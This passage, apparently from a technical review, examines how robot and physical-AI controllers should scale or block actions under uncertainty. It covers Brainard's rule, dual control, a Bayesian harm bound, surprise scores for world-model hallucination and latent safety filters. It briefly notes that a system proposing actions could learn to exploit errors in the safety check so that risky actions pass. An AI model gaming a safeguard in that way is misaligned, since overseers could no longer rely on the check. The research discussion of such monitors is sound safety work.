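A collision is close to the first case. The energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed, so at half speed it has a quarter of the energy. In this example the best magnitude is 47.5 percent of the original, but halving the magnitude scores almost as well.

A spill is closer to the second case, since half as much liquid may do about half as much damage. If the full action has an expected loss, a smaller action then has a smaller expected loss, and not acting is still better. In the third case, which includes pulling out a block that supports a load, halving the action halves the gain without reducing the risk.

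A smaller action therefore helps when harm falls faster than gain. A threshold can also favour the smaller action. If a glass block cracks only above a certain force and the smaller pull stays below it, the harm disappears and the score rises to 4.75. An engineer who doesn't know the threshold can't tell which score applies.

Slower movement may also change the chance of harm. It gives sensors more time to detect a problem, which lowers the chance, but it can also prolong exposure. A car that crosses a junction at half speed spends twice as long there. If that doubled the chance of harm to 10 percent, the half-speed action in the first row would score −0.5, the same as full speed.

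Some actions also fail if they are too small. A gripper that squeezes too gently drops the cup, and a legged robot that jumps half the width of a gap falls into it. Stopping partway through a manoeuvre can be more dangerous than completing it or never starting. *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (Hashash, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how several Waymo robotaxis met dead traffic lights during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025 and stopped in the middle of intersections.

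If harm grows with the square of magnitude, an action at half magnitude scores 2.25 and needs no simulator. Simulating the full action beats that score only if the catch rate is above 47 percent. The shared blind spot therefore strengthens the case for a smaller action, as long as the engineer knows how harm depends on magnitude.

### Brainard's rule for an uncertain effect

In 1967 the economist William Brainard worked out how much smaller an action should be when its effect is uncertain. He was writing about central banks, which change interest rates without knowing how strongly the economy will respond. Jerome Powell, as chair of the US Federal Reserve, gave a version of the principle that the Banque de France quotes: "when unsure of the potency of a medicine, start with a somewhat smaller dose."

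The same mathematics applies to an arm that has to slide a block 10 millimetres. One unit of push moves the block 2 millimetres on average, so 5 units would be right if the effect were certain. But friction varies, and the effect per unit has a variance v. If the arm pushes with u units, the expected squared distance from the target is

(10 − 2u)² + v × u²

The first term measures how far the average result falls from the target. The second grows with the size of the push, because a larger push multiplies the uncertainty. For a general target T and mean effect k, setting the derivative to zero gives

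−2k(T − ku) + 2vu = 0

u = kT / (k² + v)

Barlevy, in *Policymaking under uncertainty* (2009), gives the same result in a slightly different form.

| Variance of the effect | Best push | Expected squared miss at the best push | Expected squared miss at a push of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 25 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 50 | 100 |

With a variance of 4, the best push moves the block only halfway on average. A full push has a squared miss of 100, the same as leaving the block alone.

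The rule depends on where the uncertainty enters. If someone might knock the table, that adds to the expected miss whatever the arm does, and the best push stays the same. Barlevy explains that caution helps in Brainard's model because a larger action makes the result more variable, whereas an outside disturbance is not a reason to choose a larger or smaller action. Under this rule, a high surprise score caused by outside disturbances does not justify a gentler push.

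The rule also relies on squared error, so the penalty for uncertainty grows with the square of the push. Squared error also penalises a 5-millimetre overshoot as much as a 5-millimetre undershoot. If the overshoot would push the block off the table, the arm needs a different loss function and usually a different push.

### Actions too small to learn from

Brainard's calculation covers one action. A robot usually acts again, and what it learns from the first push affects the next. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, set out a controller with the same cautious formula, plus a term for the cost of effort, and show how it can stop learning. If the effect has variance v and random disturbances have variance Q, then after a push of u the variance of the effect is

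new variance = vQ / (u²v + Q)

A push of zero leaves the variance of the estimated effect unchanged. Suppose a push has an estimated mean effect of 2 with a variance of 100, and the disturbances also have a variance of 100. Brainard's formula gives a push of 20/104, or 0.19 units, which reduces the variance of the estimated effect only from 100 to 96.4. If the mean estimate stayed at 2 and each new target were 10 millimetres away, the arm would need 15 pushes to halve that variance.

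This is the turn-off phenomenon, in which high uncertainty leads to small actions that keep the uncertainty high. A full push of 5 units would cut the variance to 3.8 immediately, but leaving out the disturbances, its expected squared miss is 2,500, compared with about 96 for the cautious push. A push of 1 unit is a compromise that halves the variance in one step and has an expected squared miss of 164. A routing rule that shrinks every flagged action could produce the same loop, because the small actions never produce the data that would lower the score.

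In the early 1960s the control theorist Alexander Feldbaum proposed dual control, which chooses each action both for its immediate effect and for the information it will provide. The controller has to plan at least two steps ahead, because information gained at the last step can't improve a later action. A controller that looks only one step ahead therefore never acts in order to learn. When Klenske and Hennig calculated a two-step case by sampling, the expected loss was lowest on either side of zero, so the best first action was to push the system rather than leave it alone.

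Exact dual control is rarely practical because the controller would have to consider every observation each action might produce, and plan the best response to each resulting belief. *A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* (2020) notes that control researchers have called the optimum impossible to calculate for real processes.

Researchers have therefore studied restricted cases and approximations. Rantzer's *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026) derives an exact policy for linear systems with one control input. The policy adds a random component to the action so that the system's response provides more information, then drops it and treats the estimate as correct once there is enough data. *Dual Control of Linear Systems from Bilinear Observations* (2026) compares a controller that plans for changes in its uncertainty with one that does not. Across 10 sampled state estimates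 and 20 levels of uncertainty, the typical difference between their actions grew steadily as uncertainty rose. The comparison shows where planning for uncertainty changes the action, but it does not measure how much harm this would prevent.

Probing helps only if the action can affect the uncertainty. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) describes a theorem by Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse for linear systems with squared costs. The controller can safely act on its best estimate and ignore the remaining uncertainty if, and only if, its actions cannot change how uncertain that estimate will be. An arm watching a block through a fixed camera with constant noise might meet that condition, but an arm that has to push the block to learn its weight does not.

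Model uncertainty is also a reason to choose a smaller action. A planner that searches thousands of candidate actions will tend to find those whose predicted results are too good because the model is wrong. *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) observes that shrinking actions in uncertain regions can keep a planner from exploiting such errors, but is harmful when the controller needs to learn. A robot could gather data with actions of an informative size where mistakes would do little harm, and shrink uncertain actions elsewhere.

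### When caution calls for a stronger action

Robust control needs only the range of possible effects, not the probability of each one that Brainard's rule requires. It selects the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Barlevy applies this method to Brainard's problem. If every effect in the range moves the block in the intended direction, the robust push is the target distance divided by the midpoint of the range. The table applies his result to the 10-millimetre target.

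| Possible effect of one unit of push (mm) | Robust push |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 5 |
| 1 to 5 | 3.3 |
| 1 to 2.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 to 4.5 | 0 |

In the first row the uncertainty is symmetrical around 2, and the push is the same as it would be without uncertainty. In the second row the main danger is pushing too hard, so the arm pushes less. In the third row the main danger is pushing too weakly, so the arm pushes harder. In the last row the push might move the block the wrong way, and the arm does nothing.

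The robust push drops abruptly to zero, from 5 units when the range is 0.01 to 3.99 to nothing when it is −0.01 to 4.01. The worst-case miss is almost the same, at 9.95 and 10 millimetres, but the results in ordinary cases differ greatly. Barlevy counts this as a weakness of the method. It matters for a robot because engineers seldom know the end of a range that precisely.

Uncertainty about how a problem will develop if left alone can also favour a stronger action. Suppose a tray leans by 10 units, and each unit of correction reliably removes 2. The remaining lean is then multiplied by an uncertain factor with a mean of 1. If the aim is to minimise the expected sum of the squared final lean and the squared correction, the best correction is 4 units when the factor is certain and 4.76 when it has a variance of 4. The stronger correction is better in the second case because it leaves less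 lean for the uncertain factor to multiply.

Economists have found the same division in larger models. Reinhart (2003), in *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World*, notes that research since 1967 has shown that Brainard's advice does not always apply. Onatski and Stock, in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty*, found that robust policies were more aggressive in most but not all cases. Using an estimated model of the US economy, Tetlow and von zur Muehlen found that guarding against unspecified errors required stronger responses, while guarding against the worst errors in the model's dynamics required weaker ones.

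Jefferson (2024), in *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, cites persistent inflation and financial crises as cases where a weak response may let the problem grow. A car sliding towards a barrier is similar in some ways, since gentle braking under uncertainty could leave too little distance to stop. Jefferson's results are about economic models, though, and the size of the effect for a robot depends on its dynamics and how bad each outcome would be.

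### Irreversible actions and the value of waiting

So far the arm has had to decide immediately. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a wilderness area that a developer could build on now or later. Building would be irreversible, and people might learn more about the benefits of preserving the land if the developer waited. Arrow and Fisher showed that this chance to learn adds to the value of waiting, even for a decision-maker who doesn't dislike risk. Economists call the added value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

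In the robot example, suppose the chance of harm is 4 percent. Acting at once scores 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 200 = 1.6, which is better than never acting. But suppose the arm can wait for a technician who will know for certain whether the pull is safe, and waiting subtracts 3 points. Waiting then scores 0.96 × 10 − 3 = 6.6. A positive expected value is therefore not enough to justify an irreversible action when waiting would bring better information.

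Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates two measures that writers often confuse. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the decision-maker waits. Here, waiting scores 6.6 with learning and 1.6 − 3 = −1.4 without it, so the quasi-option value is 6.6 − (−1.4) = 8 points. The option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use for investments is the net benefit of waiting and learning over the best choice without learning, which is 6.6 − 1.6 = 5 points. The arm should use the net figure because the quasi-option value leaves out the 3 points lost by waiting.

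Waiting has this value only if information arrives. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would arrive whether or not the developer built anything. That assumption holds for a technician's answer, but usually not for a loose block's friction, because the arm has to touch the block to measure it. Waiting would then delay the task without providing any information.

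A small, reversible action can supply the information instead. Return to a 5 percent chance of harm, and suppose the arm pulls the block one-tenth of the way and checks the tower. If a harmful pull always shows itself by then, the arm stops, and otherwise it completes the pull. If harm grows with the square of magnitude, the small pull can cost at most 2 points, and the plan scores

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 2 = 9.4

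If harm grows in proportion, the score is 8.5. Both scores are higher than the 5.55 for simulation, because the test uses the real tower and, in this idealised case, is perfectly accurate and takes no time. If harm is fixed at 200 as soon as the block moves, the score is −0.5, the same as for pulling the block immediately.

This plan needs a pull large enough to reveal the danger and small enough for the arm to stop or recover. If the tower shows no sign of trouble until the block has moved 90 percent of the way, pulling it the first tenth of the way reveals almost nothing. A controller could use simulation to look for a pull that meets both requirements, although a shared blind spot could make the result wrong.

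### Rejecting actions by a bound on harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose judging an action by a theory that is both cautious and plausible. They compare the method to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. If only one member has the right theory, a committee that averages its members' predictions can approve a dangerous action. Using the highest prediction of harm would avoid this, but it would give a very implausible theory as much influence as a well-supported one.

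Their procedure gives each theory a prior weight and updates it by Bayes' rule. Each theory also predicts the probability that the action will cause harm. In the simplest version, the controller multiplies each theory's updated weight by this probability, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's probability of harm as the bound. It rejects the action if the bound exceeds a chosen threshold.

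An invented belief about the pull shows how this differs from an average.

| Theory | Weight | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.024 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.017 |

The products add up to 5 percent, the average chance of harm. Theory D has the largest product, so the bound is 30 percent. With a threshold of 10 percent, a controller using the average would allow the pull, while one using the bound would reject it.

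Bengio and colleagues prove that this bound holds with enough data if the observations are independent draws from the same source. A robot's observations don't meet this condition, because each action changes what the robot observes next. For that case, they rank the theories by weight and keep each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and the theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest prediction of harm among the remaining theories.

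With α at 0.25, only theories A and B remain and the bound is 1 percent. Lowering α to 0.05 keeps D as well and raises the bound to 30 percent, and lowering it to 0.01 also keeps E and raises the bound to 85 percent. For the bound to hold at all times with at least 95 percent probability, α must be less than 0.05 times the true theory's prior weight. If that weight was 0.2, α must be below 0.01, so the guarantee requires a bound at least as cautious as the 85 percent one.

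The guarantee also requires the true theory to have had some weight from the start, though that weight can be a minority of the total. If every theory leaves out the fan, the belief will settle on whichever theory fits the data best, which may still be wrong about the fall.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated game. An agent chose among 10 actions for up to 25 turns, learning about their rewards as it went, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a limit. Over 10,000 games, a small α made the safeguard reject almost every action, so the agent rarely triggered an explosion but collected little reward. An α close to 1 led to frequent explosions. Values in between performed much like a safeguard based on the average prediction, and were sometimes worse on both safety and reward, so the test doesn't show that the bound is better than an average in practice.

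A comparison safeguard that was given the true probability of harm still had many deaths when it allowed actions with up to a 10 percent chance of harm. If every turn carried a 10 percent risk, the chance of an explosion over 25 turns would be about 93 percent. A designer therefore has to set a risk limit for the whole task and derive the limit for each action from it.

The bound applies to harm rather than surprise, so it can let the arm push an odd foam block but stop it from pouring hot water onto a hand. However, the controller needs a usable definition of harm, and a fixed threshold ignores how much an action would gain. In the 10-point example, acting breaks even when the chance of harm is 10/210, or 4.8 percent. If the gain were 100 points, it would break even at 33 percent.

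Bengio and colleagues list other unsolved problems. Calculating the weights for a realistic set of theories takes a great deal of computation, and a neural network that approximates them will make errors. A system that learns to propose actions might also learn to propose ones that pass because of those errors. They also discuss faulty records. If a broken contact sensor logs a collision as a safe movement, a theory about recorded harm will fit the data better than a theory about actual harm.

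### Deliberation triggered by surprise

Hashash and colleagues use surprise to decide when a machine should deliberate. Their proposal builds on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent perceives and acts to reduce the mismatch between its predictions and its observations. A vehicle normally follows a policy learned in training. When surprise exceeds a threshold, the system simulates alternative plans and adjusts the policy.

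Observed surprise triggers deliberation. It is the Shannon surprise of the latest sensor observation, given the world model and the current policy. In the paper's example, a pedestrian steps onto the road although the vehicle has a green light. Surprise rises when the sensors detect the pedestrian, so the system deliberates after the unexpected event has happened.

Predicted surprise enters in the next step. For each alternative plan, the system adds up the entropies of the observations that it expects, and this gives each action a an expected surprise Q(a). It then changes the probability of choosing that action:

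new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−γ × θ × Q(a))

Here θ is the observed surprise on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ sets the system's confidence in its planning. Suppose the trained policy assigns a probability of 0.9 to continuing to drive and 0.1 to braking, the expected surprises are 4 and 1 respectively, and γ is 1. When θ is 0, the probabilities stay the same. The probability of braking rises to 0.33 when θ is 0.5 and to 0.69 when θ is 1.

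Entropy alone would be a poor guide to safety, because a crash that is sure to happen has low entropy. Hashash and colleagues therefore rely on a world model that gives higher probability to preferred states, including those in which crashes are avoided and people are protected. The result depends on how well those preferences represent harm. Their measure also uses total entropy, so it doesn't separate randomness from lack of knowledge.

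The system uses the same world model to calculate surprise and to simulate alternatives. When the pedestrian does something the model did not predict, the system has direct evidence that the model was inadequate, but it still uses that model to search for a new plan. It first updates its estimate of the current situation, which helps if the model can represent a pedestrian in the road and had only assigned that a low probability. If the model poorly predicts how pedestrians move there, the simulations of every plan may share the same error.

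Hashash and colleagues report that in a simulated driving task with an unforeseen jaywalker, their method handled the new situation better than two reinforcement-learning alternatives and improved inference efficiency by more than 36 percent. The comparison tests a response to surprise that has already occurred, not a system that predicts the surprise of a planned action and uses that prediction as the trigger.

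## Tests of whether surprise scores show where predictions are wrong

A routing rule works only if predictions with high surprise scores are less accurate than predictions with low ones. Researchers can check this wherever they know the true outcome, either from a recorded action or from a simulator that stands in for the real world. They compare that outcome with the world model's prediction, which gives each prediction an error as well as a score.

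These tests often use two statistics, Spearman correlation and AUROC. Spearman correlation measures how closely the ranking of predictions by surprise score matches their ranking by error. It is 1 if the rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. AUROC applies when researchers have sorted predictions into good and bad. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

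### Three kinds of hallucination

Hansen and Wang assembled 427 hours of simulated video from 210 tasks, including robot manipulation, walking, mazes and arcade games. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and held out the other ten. They classified the model's hallucinations by the stage at which each arises.

Perceptual hallucination occurs when the encoder and decoder replace an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one. If the model shows a maze with walls from its training data instead of the real ones, all its later predictions will be for the wrong maze.

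A predicted future that hardly depends on the action has been called action-marginalised hallucination. One test for it is to shuffle the actions among recordings. If the model's error with the wrong actions is less than 1.1 times its error with the right ones, the model is considered to be ignoring the actions.

Scene-diverging hallucination appears over several steps, when the imagined sequence includes something physically impossible. In Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play after a point.

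### Three scores and a correction for motion

Hansen and Wang propose three surprise scores that need no labelled failures and no extra training.

To check the decoder, the program decodes the predicted latent state into a picture, encodes that picture again, and measures the distance between the two latent states. This distance, called the round-trip residual, tends to be large when the predicted scene contains an object or layout unlike those in the training data.

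The dynamics model generates a state by starting from random noise and refining it in several steps, each of which implies an estimate of the finished state. Flow instability is how much that estimate moves, on average, over the second half of the steps. The estimate settles early when the situation and the action clearly indicate what comes next.

Variance across seeds is the spread among predicted next states when the model starts from different random noise.

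All three scores also rise when a lot is moving in the scene. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each score by the scene's motion, measured as the change in the latent state from one frame to the next, averaged over each task. With invented figures, a score of 6 in a fast game with a motion of 3 becomes 2, and a score of 2 in a nearly still scene with a motion of 0.5 becomes 4.

The measure of true error is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which expresses the similarity of two pictures in decibels. The gain is the model's ratio minus the ratio for a trivial forecast that repeats the last frame. A scene counts as divergent if the gain is zero or less, meaning the model did no better than the trivial forecast. On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each corrected score had a Spearman correlation of about −0.80 with the gain, so higher scores went with worse predictions.

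They also report how well each score, and several simpler measures, detect two of the three kinds of hallucination.

| Measure | AUROC, actions ignored | AUROC, scene divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual, corrected | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability, corrected | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variance across seeds, corrected | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.814 | 0.731 |
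| Flow instability, uncorrected | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Number of training frames | 0.596 | 0.534 |

Scene motion alone detects divergent scenes about as well as the three scores do, and slightly better than the round-trip residual. This may be partly due to how error is defined, since repeating the last frame is hard to beat in a nearly still scene, which makes the model more likely to count as divergent. Dividing by a small motion also raises the score in those scenes, so some of the agreement between score and error could come from motion. This objection applies less to the results for ignored actions, where the corrected scores beat motion by 0.065 to 0.084.

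The AUROC results compare whole tasks, and the correlation pools sequences from all 200 training tasks, so a score can do well by separating hard games from easy ones. A robot arm has to compare two pulls on the same tower, which is a narrower test because both actions belong to one task.

### Whether sparse data cause the errors

To support their view that thin data coverage causes hallucination, Hansen and Wang mapped the positions that the training data cover in four tasks. They found the largest round-trip residuals near the edges of the covered region.

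Hansen and Wang also changed the coverage of the training data to see whether the errors would change. In the original data, the 20 largest tasks supply 26 percent of the frames and the 20 smallest supply 0.7 percent. When they continued training with equal sampling from every task, the model's gain over a frozen picture was on average 0.88 decibels higher than the base model's, and the model responded more strongly to actions.

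Hansen and Wang ran a stronger test on ten tasks they had held out of training. The base model's predictions on these tasks were 12.4 decibels worse than a frozen picture. They then used the round-trip residual to choose what to explore, collected 50 attempts per task, and trained the model further on these attempts and on data from ten familiar tasks. After this training, its predictions on the new tasks were 3 decibels better than a frozen picture, and the residual had fallen along with the error, from 3.86 to 1.14.

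These experiments show that more coverage reduces hallucination, but they don't rule out other causes. More data would help almost any learned model, and Hansen and Wang tested only one size of model. The number of training frames was also close to useless as a predictor, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60. The two findings are compatible because a thousand nearly identical frames cover less than a hundred varied ones, so an engineer can't judge coverage by counting frames.

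### Imagined sequences that drift back to the familiar

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested ensemble disagreement and tracked it over time. Their world models were recurrent state space models, which carry a running memory from one latent state to the next. They trained two versions on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. They did five training runs per task, each with a different random seed. The surprise score was the disagreement among a separate ensemble of five networks that predicted the next latent state.

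Berger and colleagues generated 50-step sequences from 1,000 random starting states per run. In some sequences, the model received a new camera image at every step and predicted only one step ahead. In others, it received no further images, and a policy chose each action from the imagined state. They ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the body's true positions with the predicted ones. They trained an additional decoder to read the predicted positions from the latent state.

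In this comparison, the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement in each run counted as familiar, and the ten with the highest counted as unfamiliar. Each start was repeated ten times, so every point on the curves averages 500 sequences.

In purely imagined sequences that began from familiar starting points, disagreement stayed low even though the error in body position kept growing. In sequences that began from unfamiliar starting points, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the familiar level, while the error again accumulated. A controller that checked the disagreement score late in either kind of sequence would have found it low despite the accumulated error.

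Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor, a region of latent states that draws imagined sequences towards it. They reduced the latent states to two dimensions and plotted the typical movement from each point. A sequence that started in an unfamiliar state soon joined the most common paths in the training data, although the real body had gone elsewhere. For comparison, they plotted an ensemble model of a simulated cheetah, which used physical measurements of the body directly instead of images. The model's predictions from unfamiliar states became unstable, and disagreement among the ensemble's members stayed high. This fits the position of Frauenknecht and colleagues, who present a case in which a map of disagreement closely resembles a map of the model's true error.

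The same thing could happen with the tower. In the first moments of a pull at an odd angle, the five models' predictions of how far the tower leans differ. A few steps later, the real tower has collapsed, but the predicted tower now resembles the many standing towers in the training data, so all five models predict the same next movement.

A controller that averages the score over a sequence can miss a short period of high disagreement. Suppose disagreement during an odd pull is 1 for the first two steps and 0.1 for the other 48, while an ordinary pull scores 0.1 throughout. The averages are 0.136 and 0.1, which a threshold could easily fail to separate, but the maximum is ten times higher for the odd pull. Using the maximum would not help with the familiar starts, where disagreement stayed low throughout.

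The drift also affects predicted reward. Berger and colleagues compared the reward that the model predicted for each action sequence with the reward the sequence earned in the simulator, using 5,000 sequences for every point. The predictions were accurate when the model received a new image at every step, but consistently too high in purely imagined sequences. The familiar regions seem to coincide with successful behaviour, so a sequence that drifts into them also drifts towards high predicted reward. A planner could then give a risky pull both a low surprise score and an inflated expected gain.

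Berger and colleagues describe their evidence for the attractor as qualitative and call these results "observations rather than definitive findings". They say only that the attractor may contribute to inflated reward. The plots come from the best training run for each task and reduce each latent state to two dimensions, which discards most of its detail.

They picked the unfamiliar starting states for their high disagreement, so disagreement would probably fall somewhat afterwards even without an attractor, because extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. That can't explain the results from familiar starting states, where the same tendency would push disagreement up while the error grew.

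### Whether the two findings conflict

The two studies, whose tests differ in almost every respect, appear to disagree about whether surprise scores track error.

| | Hansen and Wang | Berger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 24 frames | 50 steps |
| Architecture | Transformer that refines each state from noise | Recurrent state space model |
| Score | Residual, instability or variance, divided by motion | Disagreement among five one-step predictors |
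| Error | Picture quality compared with a frozen frame | Distance between predicted and true body positions |
| Actions | Taken from recordings | Chosen by a policy during the imagined sequence |
| Comparison | Between sequences | Between steps of a sequence |

The findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Suppose three imagined sequences have average scores of 1, 2 and 3 and final errors of 10, 20 and 30. The scores rank the sequences correctly by error. But within each sequence, the score could still fall from the first step to the last while the error rises. A controller could then use the score to choose between two plans, but not to decide how far into a plan the prediction remains reliable.

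The other differences may matter too. Predictions have more time to drift over a longer sequence. A policy that acts on imagined states may also steer towards familiar ones, whereas recorded actions stay the same however far the predictions drift.

It is unclear whether the scores from Hansen and Wang would detect an attractor. A familiar latent state should decode into a familiar picture and encode back to nearly the same state, which would give a low residual even if the real scene were completely different. Neither study answers this question, because neither tests the other's scores. An experiment to answer it would compute all four scores at every step of a long sequence, in both architectures, and compare them with the same physical error.

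Until then, giving the model new camera images is the safer way to reduce errors from unfamiliar starting points. In the tests by Berger and colleagues, these errors fell once the model began to receive new images. This is another reason for a robot arm to move in short steps and take a new image after each one.

### Finding the wrong part of a scene

*MEND* tests a surprise score that can also show where a prediction is wrong, such as which block is in the wrong place, which a single score for the whole prediction can't do. Its world model divides each latent state into 196 patches. A second, smaller network trains on pairs of consecutive real states, with random noise added to the later one, and learns to point back towards the clean version. Given a predicted state, this network returns an arrow for each patch showing how far and in which direction the patch would have to move to become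 plausible, and long arrows mean a high score.

The method needs no examples labelled as hallucinations, but the test does need labels. It counts a prediction as wrong if its error is above the median, so half the predictions count as wrong whether or not their errors would matter to a robot.

In a simulated room with a wall, the score had an AUROC of 0.801, compared with 0.648 for a simple density score. In a maze, its AUROC was 0.691, compared with 0.631 for the density score. The network located errors better in the maze than in the room, with an average precision of 0.874 compared with 0.712 (chance is 0.50). Errors in the maze tend to involve the agent, which occupies a small part of the picture.

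*MEND* also classifies hallucinations differently from Hansen and Wang. An unreachable state is a predicted scene that no action could produce from the current one, such as a block hanging in mid-air. An incorrect action outcome is a predicted scene that a different action would produce, such as the left block coming out after the arm pulls the right one.

The score ignores the action, so it is meant to detect unreachable states. Giving the network the action did not improve detection. A separate check tried to infer the action from the predicted change, but its AUROC was 0.490, no better than chance. The world model had received the action as an input, so even its wrong predictions usually looked consistent with that action.

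The approach assumes that wrong predictions look different from valid states. The drift that Berger and colleagues describe could break this assumption. Once an imagined tower has turned into a familiar one, each later step can be a valid continuation of the one before, so the arrows would be short even though the prediction is wrong.

Knowing where a prediction is wrong is also not enough to correct it. Moving the predicted state along the arrows reduced its error by only 6.4 percent in the room and 3.0 percent in the maze. The tests did not include a controller that acted on the score.

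### Calibrated confidence in video world models

Video world models can have billions of parameters, so training several of them to measure disagreement is usually too expensive. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a small network, called a probe, that takes the video model's internal features as input. For each small part of the predicted video, the probe estimates the probability that the error is below a chosen limit.

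One version of the probe learns by minimising the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the patch is accurate and 0 if it is not. The expected score is lowest when the stated probability matches how often patches are accurate. If a patch is accurate 70 percent of the time, a stated probability of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, while a stated probability of 1 has an expected score of 0.30.

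If a probe is calibrated, about 70 percent of the patches to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are accurate. Mei and colleagues trained and tested three versions on recordings of a real robot arm in 24 environments, and reported low calibration errors for all three.

Routing also requires a probe to tell good predictions from bad ones, which calibration doesn't guarantee. If 90 percent of all patches are accurate, a probe that gives every patch a probability of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the accurate patches from the rest. The correlation between confidence and error, which should be negative, measures this ability, and the results were weaker than those for calibration. A version with one fixed error limit had a correlation of −0.373, and a version that accepts any limit had −0.172. A version that sorts errors into classes had a positive correlation, which changed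 to −0.130 when Mei and colleagues left out the largest errors. They attribute the problem to a shortage of training examples with large errors, which are the errors that matter most for routing.

*ConfAL-WM* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the probe to a video model with 2.33 billion parameters and tested it on simulated two-armed robots. Spearman correlations between predicted risk and true error were 0.540 for patches, 0.590 for frames and 0.595 for whole episodes. The episode correlation comes from 50 episodes, one per task, so by a standard approximation the true value could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.75. The probe was also trained on other episodes from the same simulated dataset, so the test doesn't show how well it would work on an unfamiliar robot.

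The probe's risk maps are approximate. Based on the overlap that Liu and colleagues report, about 7 of the 32 patches it rates riskiest in each frame (5 percent of 640) are also among the 32 with the largest errors. Random choice would give fewer than 2. They describe the probe as a signal for ranking and say it cannot reproduce the exact boundaries of an error.

These AUROC figures don't directly give the number of missed alarms. For a rough conversion, suppose the scores of good and bad predictions follow bell curves of equal width, and an engineer sets the threshold so that 10 percent of good predictions trigger an alarm.

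| Test | AUROC | Share of bad predictions caught |
|---|---|---|
| *MEND*, maze | 0.691 | 28% |
| Liu and colleagues, worst 5 percent of patches | 0.761 | 39% |
| *MEND*, room with a wall | 0.801 | 47% |
| Hansen and Wang, flow instability on divergent scenes | 0.939 | 82% |

On these assumptions, more than half of the bad predictions would pass even at an AUROC of 0.8. The 82 percent figure comes from comparing whole tasks, so it may not apply when comparing two actions in the same task.

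### Prediction error and physical harm

Most of these results come from simulators, which leave out much of what can go wrong with a real machine. Hansen and Wang list sensor noise and partly hidden scenes among the conditions they have not tested. Mei and colleagues recorded 50 sequences on a real arm under unfamiliar conditions, ten for each of five changes: background, lighting, clutter, target object and the appearance of the gripper. Their maps of low confidence marked visible errors in the predicted videos. However, the guarantee of calibration holds only within the training distribution, and several of the changes affected only how the scene looked. For instance, the towels and soft toys attached to the gripper were too light to alter its movement noticeably, whereas a glued block looks ordinary but behaves differently.

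The tests also use error measures that have little to do with damage. Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a misplaced block makes 1 percent of the pixels wrong by 0.3. The mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.3², or 0.0009. A lamp that makes every pixel 0.03 brighter than predicted produces the same error, and so the same peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 decibels, but only the misplaced block could bring the tower down. Body positions, which Berger and colleagues use, are closer to what matters physically, but the size of a position error doesn't show whether a hand missed a cup by two centimetres or hit a person.

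Better prediction doesn't guarantee better performance on a task. When Hansen and Wang trained their model further on random movements from the ten new tasks, its predictions went from 12.5 decibels worse than a frozen picture to 2.7 decibels better. But the average score of a planner using the model on those tasks fell from 0.276 to 0.228, on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop could be partly chance, since there were only three attempts per task. Training on data from expert behaviour improved the predictions by a similar amount but raised the score to 0.362, probably because the data covered the situations that arise in a successful attempt.

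## Robot experiments that block or replace surprising actions

Most of the tests described so far only compared a surprise score with a prediction error. In the experiments below, a filter checks each planned action before the robot carries it out, and usually replaces any action that fails the check. The filter is usually a latent safety filter, a program between the policy and the motors that evaluates each action in a world model's latent space.

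### How a latent safety filter works

Engineers prepare the filter before the robot starts work. They first train a classifier on labelled latent states. Its output is a margin ℓ(z), which is positive for a safe state and negative for a failure such as a fallen tower. Reinforcement learning on the world model's imagined sequences then produces two things, a safety value V and a backup policy. The safety value obeys

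V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(next z) }

Because of the minimum, a state is rated only as safe as the worst moment that follows from it. The maximum is based on the assumption that the robot always takes the best available action.

Suppose the tower is standing and its margin is 0.8. The world model predicts that continuing the pull leads to a state with a value of −0.4, holding still to 0.1, and letting go to 0.5. The current state then has a value of 0.5, the smaller of the margin and the best predicted value. Later in the pull, the best available action might lead to a state with a value of −0.4. The tower would still be standing, but the state's value would be −0.4 because nothing the arm could do would save the tower.

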